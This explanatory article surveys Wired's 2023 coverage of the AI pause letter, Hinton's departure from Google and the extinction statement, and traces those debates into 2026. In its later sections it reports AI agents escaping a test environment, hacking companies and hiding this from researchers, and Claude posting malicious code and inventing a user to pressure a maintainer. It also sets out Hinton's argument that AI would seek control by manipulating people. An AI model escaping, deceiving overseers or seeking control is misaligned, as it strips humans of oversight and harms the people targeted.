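# Wired's reporting on the 2023 AI pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton and extinction warnings

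## Wired, Will Knight and AI news in early 2023

Wired is an American magazine about technology and its effects on culture, the economy and politics. Its first issue came out in January 1993, and Condé Nast now publishes it in print and online. In the spring of 2023, three events brought into the general news a worry long familiar to some AI researchers, that artificial intelligence might one day destroy humanity. Specialists call such a danger an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Wired covered all three events, often through its senior writer Will Knight.

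- Late March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Knight and Paresh Dave wrote Wired's article, "In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT".
- 1 May 2023: news broke that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks on which current AI depends, had left Google. Wired ran "What Really Made Geoffrey Hinton Into an AI Doomer". "AI doomer" is an informal and often dismissive label for someone who thinks AI may well cause a catastrophe for humanity.
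- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Knight's article was "Runaway AI Is an Extinction Risk, Experts Warn".

Later in the year, Wired returned to the pause letter in an article headlined "A Letter Prompted Talk of AI Doomsday. Many Who Signed Weren't Actually AI Doomers".

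This account uses only the headlines and bylines of Wired's articles. It otherwise relies on the documents that Wired reported on, an interview that Knight gave in October 2023 to the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, and what other people have written about the coverage. It describes whom an article quoted or how it argued only where an independent source records this.

That matters because much of the interest in this coverage is about framing, meaning the choice of words, emphasis and sources that suggests how readers should understand an event. A headline is a rather unreliable piece of framing because editors often write it and have to compress. The first of the four mentions a pause "on ChatGPT", for instance, although the letter did not call for a pause on ChatGPT itself but for a halt to the training of stronger systems.

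### Knight's beat

Knight told Arthur Holland Michel, in an interview for the Carnegie Council, that he joined the British weekly New Scientist after college, during one of the "AI winters", when interest in the field had faded. He remembered buying a university textbook on AI with one small chapter on neural networks. Spam filtering was the exciting application of machine learning at the time.

In 2008 Knight moved to MIT Technology Review, where he became senior editor for AI. According to his author page there, he covered machine learning, automated driving and robotics. His short biography on the website of Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, also lists China's AI boom. The author page lists articles up to October 2019. Wired then hired him to cover artificial intelligence, according to Talking Biz News, a site about business journalism.

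Knight said that he tried to focus on the most important consequences of AI, which often involved "the power of particular companies, international relations, and the rights of individuals". He divided his time between these questions and fundamental advances, because he thought it important to understand how the technology works, which he found to be one of the hardest parts of the job in 2023. His reporting on military AI covered both the technology and its consequences. He took up the subject because he thought the existing stories, mostly about Maven, a Google project for the Pentagon, were knee-jerk. He spent a long time building contacts, and then wrote about autonomous systems that the US Fifth Fleet was testing in the Gulf of Oman.

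His list of subjects does not include extinction, and in the same interview he worried that talk of it was drawing attention away from more immediate problems. The interview took place about five months after the extinction statement, so it is good evidence of how Knight saw his work by the autumn but weaker evidence of what he thought while writing the spring's articles.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. A user types a question or an instruction and the program answers in fluent prose. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. OpenAI then had people rate the model's answers and trained it further to produce the kind they preferred. By early February 2023 ChatGPT had more than 100 million users, and Google was announcing a rival, Bard. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4,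 a more capable model that accepted images as well as text. The pause letter, which followed within weeks, used GPT-4 as its benchmark.

AI had made headlines before, as when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Knight, who interviewed both Kasparov and the machine's builders, gave the Carnegie Council two reasons why ChatGPT was different. The first was that it surprised many researchers, who had thought this kind of machine learning would not lead to fluent language. More data and computing power produced some of the missing abilities, which people found unsettling as well as impressive, since nobody could say with confidence what would come next. The second was that ChatGPT uses language. When people talk, each assumes a mind behind the other's words, and a program that holds a conversation triggers that assumption much more strongly than a chess computer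 does. Anybody could also try ChatGPT for themselves.

Success with language also revived interest in artificial general intelligence, or AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) point out in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* that the term has no agreed definition, and that some people stretch it to cover consciousness or an intelligence far beyond the human. OpenAI and several other companies had nonetheless made AGI their declared goal. Readers in the spring of 2023 could therefore use a chatbot and also read that its makers were aiming at something much more powerful.

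### How the news changed

Ryazanov and colleagues measured how ChatGPT's launch affected news about AI. They selected 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that don't require a subscription, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. They collected articles published on these sites between 31 May 2022 and 31 May 2023, six months on either side of the launch. After removing duplicates and false hits, they had 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, in a total of 49,120 sentences.

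They then used software to label the "semantic frames" in those sentences. A semantic frame is a standard situation that a word calls up, together with its roles, and is narrower than framing. In Knight's headline "Runaway AI Is an Extinction Risk, Experts Warn", the word "warn" calls up the frame Warning, "experts" fill the role of speaker, and the rest is the message. Counting such frames before and after the launch shows which situations became more common in sentences about AI. The three researchers also randomly picked 400 sentences with a danger-related frame, half from each period, and two people coded by hand whether AI appeared in them as the source of the danger.

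| Measure in Ryazanov and colleagues' sample | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger-related frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source of danger, first coder | 35% | 64% |
| Danger sentences with AI as the source of danger, second coder | 31% | 67.5% |
| Articles mentioning AGI | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

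The paper's abstract describes a tenfold rise in attention, but the monthly counts show a rise of a little over sixfold, which is the safer figure for the whole sample. Coverage roughly tripled at BuzzFeed and grew about tenfold at the Indian sites, while only about 1% of Fox News's articles in the sample came from before the launch.

Among the danger-related frames, Warning grew fastest, from 37 occurrences in the first half-year to 845 in the second, and its share of all frames tripled. Frames for making statements and for holding a leadership position also took a larger share, which Ryazanov and colleagues read as a sign that experts, executives and politicians had become more prominent in the coverage. The spring's three events fit this pattern, since in each, well-known people issued a warning.

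The researchers read the sentences and found that much of the increase came from specific dangers, such as email fraud and cheating in school exams, so these numbers shouldn't be treated as a measure of extinction talk. Vague or unspecified threats from AI also grew, from 13% to 28% of the danger sentences by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of these may well echo the pause letter and Hinton's departure, but the coding doesn't show how many. The extinction statement can explain very little of the change, because it appeared one day before the collection period ended. Ryazanov and colleagues claim no causal link between any single event and the shift in language.

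The figures for AGI also need careful reading. The share of articles that mention it did not move. The number of articles went from 15 to 100, however, because there was so much more AI news altogether. Somebody who read only about AI would have met the idea no more often than before, while an ordinary reader of the news would have met it far more often. (An article can of course discuss extinction without using the term AGI, so this is only a rough proxy.)

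Wired is not among the 18 sites. Ryazanov and colleagues chose them to study what the broad public reads, and they concede that specialised outlets such as Wired may be as influential or more so in shaping high-level debate about AI. Their results describe the news environment in which Wired's articles appeared, but not whether Wired's own coverage changed at the same time, earlier or in the opposite direction.

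*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reports that existential risks accounted for 6.7% of North American coverage of AI's risks and 9.0% of European coverage. In North America, societal risks came first, at 50.9%, followed by risks to legal and other rights, at 32.9%. The categories overlap, so the percentages for all of them add up to more than 100. Even so, extinction was a minor theme in the press as a whole, though it may have seemed prominent in the weeks around the letter and the statement.

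Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) included Wired in their sample for *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They gathered online articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in six countries, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find those that reported a negative impact of AI, and sorted the impacts into seven categories of risk. Of the 12,385 articles that remained, 435 came from wired.com. They report their findings by country and, within the United States, by the outlet's political leaning, but not for Wired alone. Wired is in the "Left-Center" group with the New York Times, the Washington Post and many others, and it supplied only about a tenth of that group's articles, so the group's results are weak evidence about Wired's own coverage.

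The number 435 doesn't measure how worried Wired was either. Every article in the final sample had already passed a filter for negative impacts, so the sample can't show what share of Wired's AI coverage dealt with harm. The categories also don't isolate existential risk. The closest one, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", combines systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes with systems that simply work badly. About 20% of the American articles fell into it. Allaham and colleagues note that, within this category, right-leaning outlets tended to write about mass harm or extinction and left-leaning ones about weak safeguards, but they give no such description for the centre-left group.

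Echauri (2024), in *Tech trends*, studied Wired itself, analysing the themes of the magazine's website between 2021 and 2023. Scholars have traditionally accused Wired of technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change more or less by itself. Echauri found that its coverage took part in waves of hype but had moved away from determinism, and called the treatment moderate, comprehensive and varied. The analysis covered generative AI (which produces text and images), the metaverse and NFTs (digital certificates of ownership that people traded for large sums in 2021), so its findings concern Wired's coverage of fashionable technologies more than its coverage of extinction warnings.

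## The pause letter and the people who signed it

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), to give the pause letter its formal title, fills less than two pages. It bears the date 22 March 2023, although reports of it appeared on 29 March. The institute's proposal had several steps:

1. All AI labs would immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months.
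2. The pause would be public and verifiable, and would include "all key actors".
3. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments would step in and impose a moratorium.
4. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for advanced AI, and outside experts would audit them. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".
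5. Meanwhile, developers would help policymakers to set up lasting oversight. The institute wanted new regulators, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real, a system of audits and certificates, legal liability for harm caused by AI, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption.

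The letter's proposal is narrower than the phrase "AI pause" suggests. Two days after the first reports, the institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to ban AI research in general. The threshold is rather loose, however. The letter gives no measure of how powerful a system is, and the FAQ refers to models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different test because a smaller model can outperform a larger one with better training.

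The institute gave its reasons mostly as questions. Should people let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth? Should they automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones? Should they develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace them? Should they risk losing control of their civilisation? The institute argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not make such decisions. It said the labs were in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody, including their creators, could understand, predict or reliably control. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the institute replied that that point had come.

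The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter. Several works in its notes deal with existential risk, but the notes also cite a well-known 2021 critique of large language models that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote. Somebody worried only about propaganda or jobs could therefore find a reason to sign. Bender, however, called the letter "dripping with #AIHype", according to Axios' *AI's great "pause" debate* (2023), which also reported the objection that a distant apocalypse distracts from present harms.

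### Who signed, and how many

The institute's list of prominent signatories begins with Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. It also includes Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, three researchers from Google's AI lab DeepMind, and Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI. The list does not include the chief executives of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

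Sources disagree about the total number of signatures. Business Insider reported 1,125 in the first days, and the institute's PDF of 5 May 2023 shows 27,565. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper two MIT students wrote that spring, mentions over 50,000 in less than two months. But *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024), written a year after the letter by the institute's executive director, still gives "more than 30,000". The institute's website showed 31,810 in August 2026.

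The figure of 50,000 is hard to reconcile with the institute's counts over time. Struckman and Kupiec don't explain the number, but they may have included signatures that the institute had not yet checked or that it later removed. The institute's counts are safer to use. They also suggest that the letter's appeal was brief, since about 87% of the signatures on the 2026 page were there after the first six weeks.

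### Altman's and Yudkowsky's objections

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to a pause when asked about it on a podcast that week, Mollman (2023) reported. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, responded in mid-April at an event at MIT. He agreed with "parts of the thrust" but said the letter "lacked technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Business Insider. He also denied an earlier version's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5, Dixit (2023) reported in *'Lacked technical nuance'*. The final text doesn't mention GPT-5.

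Altman's complaint about nuance is partly fair, because the institute had defined the threshold loosely. A limit on computing power, for instance, would have made it much clearer which training runs a lab should stop. The complaint is less convincing as a reason for not signing any public warning, since at the end of May Altman signed the extinction statement, which, as Fortune (2023) remarked, is hardly more nuanced than the letter.

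Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AGI since 2001 and had long warned of its dangers, refused to sign for nearly the opposite reason. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an essay for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that he respected the signatories and that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he thought the letter understated the danger. The institute had written about "human-competitive" intelligence, whereas Yudkowsky cared about what would happen once AI became smarter than people. He also thought the letter asked for too little, and wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban.

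Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known "doomers" of the time, did not sign the letter, but Nate Soares, who ran the research institute Yudkowsky had co-founded, did. Whether someone signed is a poor guide to how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

### Were the signatories "doomers"?

Wired later said in a headline that many of the people who signed "Weren't Actually AI Doomers". The most direct evidence on this is a paper by Struckman and Kupiec, who asked signatories why they had signed.

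The researchers sent 143 emails, to the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They requested a half-hour interview and offered two online questionnaires to people who didn't have time for one. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. The participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company heads. All of them read and approved what the paper reports about them.

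Almost none of the signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that any of them expected one. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the request and the reasons for it were both wrong, and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. They signed anyway because they wanted companies, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was counting on regulators, and others hoped the public would come to understand AI better.

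Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not, in the words of an anonymous respondent, "envision the apocalyptic scenario that some parts of the document warn about". Everybody was worried about speed. Winfield called releasing systems that their makers don't understand "just bad engineering", and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), pointed out that civil engineers do not test a new kind of bridge on the public.

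The signatories mostly described near-term dangers. Several feared misinformation and political manipulation. Benjamin Rosman, a South African computer scientist, expected fraudsters to clone voices for fake kidnappings. Most interviewees mentioned job losses, though they disagreed about how bad these would be. Many also worried about the concentration of power, and Reiner thought a few companies were close to becoming more powerful than the largest states.

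Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, is the clearest example of a signatory who was not a doomer. He "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but signed it because he saw it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders agreed that AI was too important to leave to the free market. "Doomsday is not upon us," he told the students, without taking a position on whether it would come. James Koppel, who had researched programming tools at MIT, worried most about existential risk. He thought it unsafe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4, and argued that even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build powerful AI.

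Vardi was among three participants who raised the idea of regulating advanced AI as tightly as nuclear and biological weapons, though one might have expected him to want much milder rules than Koppel. It isn't obvious whether the label "doomer" fits Rosman. His examples were mostly of fraud and misuse, but he also thought that with AI there might be "only one shot at getting something right", and he feared that somebody might use it to make poisons that could kill large numbers of people.

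The paper offers limited support for Wired's headline. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for an MIT class, and they acknowledge an "exceptionally small sample size" and sampling bias. Their 37 contributions amount to about 0.13% of the signatures on the institute's list that May. The people they approached were also unusual, because the institute had personally invited hundreds of experts to sign before publication, while most of the later signatories came to the letter after it was in the news. Replying was voluntary, and people with mixed feelings about the letter may have been especially keen to explain themselves.

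Both questionnaires had people rate statements from 1 to 5, such as that a moratorium was necessary or that AGI was likely within a lifetime. Neither included a question about the probability of extinction, so the "large majority" rests on the students' reading of interviews and written comments, and they give no count for it. "Many" in the headline is defensible if it means a good number of people, but nobody can turn it into a percentage of all signatories.

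Struckman and Kupiec were more careful in a shorter version they later wrote for a computing magazine. They wrote that most participants agreed with the spirit of the letter, and that many "neither anticipated nor advocated for a pause" and did not have existential risk as their main concern. This claim is weaker than the one about the apocalyptic scenario, because a person can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something else. It also fits the quotations better. They repeated the figure of 50,000 signatures, again without explaining it.

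### What became of the request

The labs did not pause. In March 2024, Aguirre still described the race to build more powerful systems as out of control and unregulated, and Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* later called the 2023 pause "largely ignored".

That article reported on the institute's next attempt, an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that such a system would be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The new statement answered part of Yudkowsky's objection by setting no six-month limit and addressing AI beyond the human level. More than 800 people had signed at the launch, including Bengio, Wozniak and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a former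 national security adviser to Barack Obama. By August 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as for the pause letter.

In 2026 similar requests began to come from inside the labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way of pausing AI. The proposal gave few specifics, and one critic told Scientific American that he did not think it was genuine (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training.

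A week after that disclosure, employees of the leading labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,200 two days later. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, estimated that about 4% of staff at the main labs had signed, and that the share was much higher among the most prominent people.

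The employees asked for less than the institute had in 2023. They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, but did not call for anyone to stop training. They said this was because no company or country was in a position to slow down alone. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, made a similar point to Struckman and Kupiec in 2023, when he attributed the low odds of a pause partly to the companies' distrust of one another. The institute had tried to address this by asking for a verifiable pause that included everyone, but it had no way to verify one.

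In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September 2026, Amodei linked to the 2023 letter and wrote that pausing "made little sense back then". He argued that the question had always been what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared using them to study the dangers of advanced AI to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he wrote, models were capable enough to learn from, and AI was speeding up its own development. He proposed employee-like access to the labs for outside evaluators, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination between governments worldwide.

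This is a good argument about safety research, but it doesn't cover everything in the letter. Regulators, audits and liability rules take years to set up, and the institute planned to start on them during the pause. That work did not depend on how capable the models of 2023 were. Amodei's outside evaluators are also similar to the independent auditors the institute had asked for.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the essay, although only Musk had signed the 2023 letter. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly at the suggestion of the company that was winning the race. Some politicians wanted to go further than the companies, and Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development.

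In November Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so that it could improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about a quarter of the minimum that the institute had asked for in 2023, and the delay applied to only one company. Amodei maintained in the essay that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then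 build it first.

The forecaster Eli Lifland disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). He welcomed Anthropic's steps but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thought an international agreement was probably necessary. He wanted a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating.

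## Hinton's departure and the extinction statement

Geoffrey Hinton did not sign the pause letter. He still worked for Google in March 2023 and did not want to criticise it or any other company in public until he had resigned. His resignation became news on 1 May. It mattered because he had helped to invent the technology he was now warning about.

Hinton took up neural networks in 1972, as a graduate student at Edinburgh, when few researchers believed in them. These are mathematical models that roughly imitate the brain and learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. He did fundamental work on back-propagation, which calculates how to change each connection to reduce the network's errors. In 1986 he proposed a way to predict the next word in a sequence, the idea behind today's large language models, according to CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could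 take control from humans*. In 2012 he and two students at Toronto built a network that learned to recognise common objects in photographs. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton joined Google in 2013 (Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*). One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later became OpenAI's chief scientist. Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics with John Hopfield.

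### Leaving Google

Hinton, who was 75, announced his departure in an interview with Cade Metz of the New York Times. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have. In the near term, he expected fake text and images to spread until ordinary people could no longer tell what was true, and he feared for jobs. In the longer term, he thought AI might threaten humanity, because systems pick up unexpected behaviour from their data and people were beginning to let them run the code they generated. He said Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year, but that Microsoft's new chatbot had since drawn it into a race.

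The same day, Hinton objected that the article implied he had left Google so that he could criticise it. He wrote that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly". His warning rested on an argument about the technology that other people could judge for themselves, rather than on inside information. He later said that his age was also part of the reason he left.

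Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, replied for the company and thanked Hinton for a decade of contributions. He did not address Hinton's argument, but told Prakash that Google remained committed to "a responsible approach" and was learning about emerging risks "while also innovating boldly".

### Why machines might take control

Hinton explained himself more fully two days later at EmTech Digital, a conference run by MIT Technology Review. For most of his career he had thought computer models weaker than the brain, and had expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more. Large language models changed his mind. GPT-4 was starting to do commonsense reasoning, he said, and such models know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person with far fewer connections, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. He suspected that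 they might be learning in a better way than the brain does. (Some of the difference must come from how much text they take in, which is far more than anyone could read. Hinton regards that as an advantage in itself: a doctor who had seen 100 million patients would notice trends that a doctor with a thousand would miss.)

His other reason is that models can be copied. Identical copies can run on many machines at once, learn from different material and pool the changes to their weights, so that "whenever one learns anything, all the others know it", as he put it. A person who understands quantum mechanics has to teach it to somebody else slowly, in words. A model can also outlive its hardware, because anyone who has kept the weights can run it on another machine. Hinton's account of pooling fairly describes how companies train large models, although the copies that answer the public's questions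 do not ordinarily teach one another this way.

Hinton said the danger comes when people give a capable AI system the power to set its own subgoals, the intermediate steps towards whatever goal it has. More control helps with almost any goal, he argued, so the system would soon find that seeking control is a good subgoal. It would not need a body or weapons, because a system that had read every novel and everything Machiavelli wrote would know how to manipulate people into acting for it. Hinton thought it "quite conceivable" that humanity was a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence.

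*'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) recounts an example Hinton discussed in September 2026, in which an AI is given the task of reducing carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people, while a really smart one would realise that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world. But a system can understand an intention without caring about it, and Hinton thinks present systems mainly pursue the goals people give them, regardless of the effect on human wellbeing. Even a benevolent superintelligence might often take control because that was the way to get things done.

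Hinton doubts that people could control an AI system more intelligent than they are. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 at which he compared human supervision to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult" and said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The comparison is loose because developers choose how to train a model, while a five-year-old doesn't design the adult. Hinton replies that training on people's ratings only produces answers that people like. That doesn't guarantee the model has the goals its developers intended.

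Some critics say Hinton overrates the machines. Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, accused him of falling for the "ELIZA effect", named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users credited it with understanding it did not have. Emily Bender, the linguist who had criticised the pause letter, also objects to treating fluent text as a sign of meaning. This is a serious objection to his claim that language models understand what they write, but it has less force against the claim that they could be dangerous, since a program that can break into computers is dangerous whether or not it understands anything in the human sense.

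Disconnect also wrote after Hinton's Nobel Prize that the threat was still science fiction. That claim is harder to maintain now. The OpenAI agents that escaped in July 2026 cooperated in their attack on the AI company Hugging Face and hid what they were doing from the researchers. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Hinton in Toronto, described a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code to a real software project and invented a user to pressure its maintainer. In both cases the agents pursued a task in ways nobody had approved. This is strong evidence for the part of Hinton's argument about subgoals, but much weaker evidence that such systems would seek lasting control over people.

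### Ten to twenty per cent

*辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that in 2023 Hinton put the chance of AI having catastrophic consequences for humanity at roughly 10%, and that he raised the figure a year later. In an interview that CBS broadcast in April 2025, he put the chance of AI eventually taking control from humans at 10 to 20%, TechSpot reported. He has called this a wild guess. Fortune quoted a much more cautious statement from the same interview, that the probability was "very likely more than 1%". That December he told CNN that he had become more worried because AI had improved faster than he expected at reasoning and at deceiving people, but he kept his estimate at 10 to 20%, Storyboard18 reported.

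Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, complained in September 2026 that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied in the Guardian that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (quoted in Constantin 2026, *'We're creating alien beings'*). Huang is right that no experiment or record of past cases supports the number. That is a reason to treat it as a rough expression of Hinton's judgment, and equally to distrust anyone who is sure the risk is close to zero.

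People who repeat the estimate often change its meaning. On CBS, Hinton was estimating the chance of a takeover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives 10 to 20% as his estimate of human extinction, and Constantin describes it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity. But Hinton said in 2023 that digital intelligences might keep people around for a while "to keep the power stations running", so a takeover need not mean immediate extinction.

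The distinction might explain a puzzling headline from October 2026. Eight days after the Guardian interview, El País quoted Hinton as saying "I'm not a doomer" and that there was a 1% chance AI "will destroy us" (Alpañés, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*). He may have meant extinction this time, or he may just have picked a different number. In November, Channel 4 News asked him whether AI might exterminate mankind, and he answered that there was "a significant chance of that" (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*). Some people would call even 1% significant when the outcome is extinction. The safest reading is that 10 to 20% is his usual figure for a takeover and that he has no fixed figure for extinction.

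His views on what to do have also shifted. In 2023 he had no solution. He thought stopping might be rational, but that competition between companies and countries made it unlikely. He hoped countries could cooperate, since a takeover would be bad for all of them. By 2025 he was trying to persuade governments, and he described a visit to China with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, to explain the danger to a member of the Politburo. In September 2026 he addressed a closed briefing for US senators and told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to act. He wanted independent evaluators to test models, and said regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes. In October he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

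The steering wheel metaphor is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's description of him two months later as firmly in favour of slowing down. Perhaps he wants both, but a government that made developers wait for an evaluator's approval would be slowing them down.

### What "doomer" means

"Doomer" can mean someone who takes the risk of catastrophe seriously, or someone who expects a catastrophe and has more or less given up hope. In May 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, used the word in the milder sense and did not object to it as a label. In the New York Times report by Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, he said that even people in AI wrongly believed "that there only are a handful of doomers", when many would privately express concern.

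Others use "doomer" as a rebuke. Disconnect called "AI safety" the charitable name for Hinton's outlook and "doomer" the less charitable one. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which followed, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, including Hinton, and notes that many in this camp would rather be called AI safety advocates. Stuart Russell told Obsolete that their case "isn't about imminence", so a disappointing product could not refute it. Sacks's verdict was also premature, since a year later Axios was reporting "breathtaking leaps" in AI's autonomy and hacking ability.

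The label also groups together people with very different expectations. Mattila reports in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that David Krueger, a former Cambridge professor, thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course. Axios collected several lower estimates, including one from Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend).

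| Person | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from humans | TechSpot |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 1% | AI "will destroy us" | Alpañés |
| Hubinger, 2026 | over 10% | Human extinction within ten years | Axios |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Krueger | more than 50% | Human extinction, if governments do not change course | Mattila |

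Hinton is a doomer in Hendrycks's sense, because he puts the chance of losing control to machines at 10 to 20%, which is a serious risk by any ordinary standard. He isn't a doomer in the sense of someone who expects the worst, since his estimate implies that people will probably stay in control. He also doesn't sound resigned. He told Kennedy that people could still do a lot to prevent extinction, and complained that they were not putting nearly enough effort into it. Wired's headline about what "made" him a doomer is defensible, but a reader could easily take it to mean that Hinton thought humanity was finished.

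### Twenty-two words

Four weeks after Hinton's departure became public, his name appeared first among the signatories of the extinction statement. The full statement reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

In a preamble to its *Statement on AI Risk*, the Center for AI Safety said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that the others know it too. Researchers who worry in private may keep quiet for fear of looking foolish, and each may believe they are alone. A public list of names lets them see that others share their concern, even if nobody on it learns anything new about AI.

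Krueger suggested using a single sentence. A longer text would have given people more to disagree with, and the organisers wanted experts to be able to sign even if they had different views on the specific dangers or remedies. Hendrycks told Roose that "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message.

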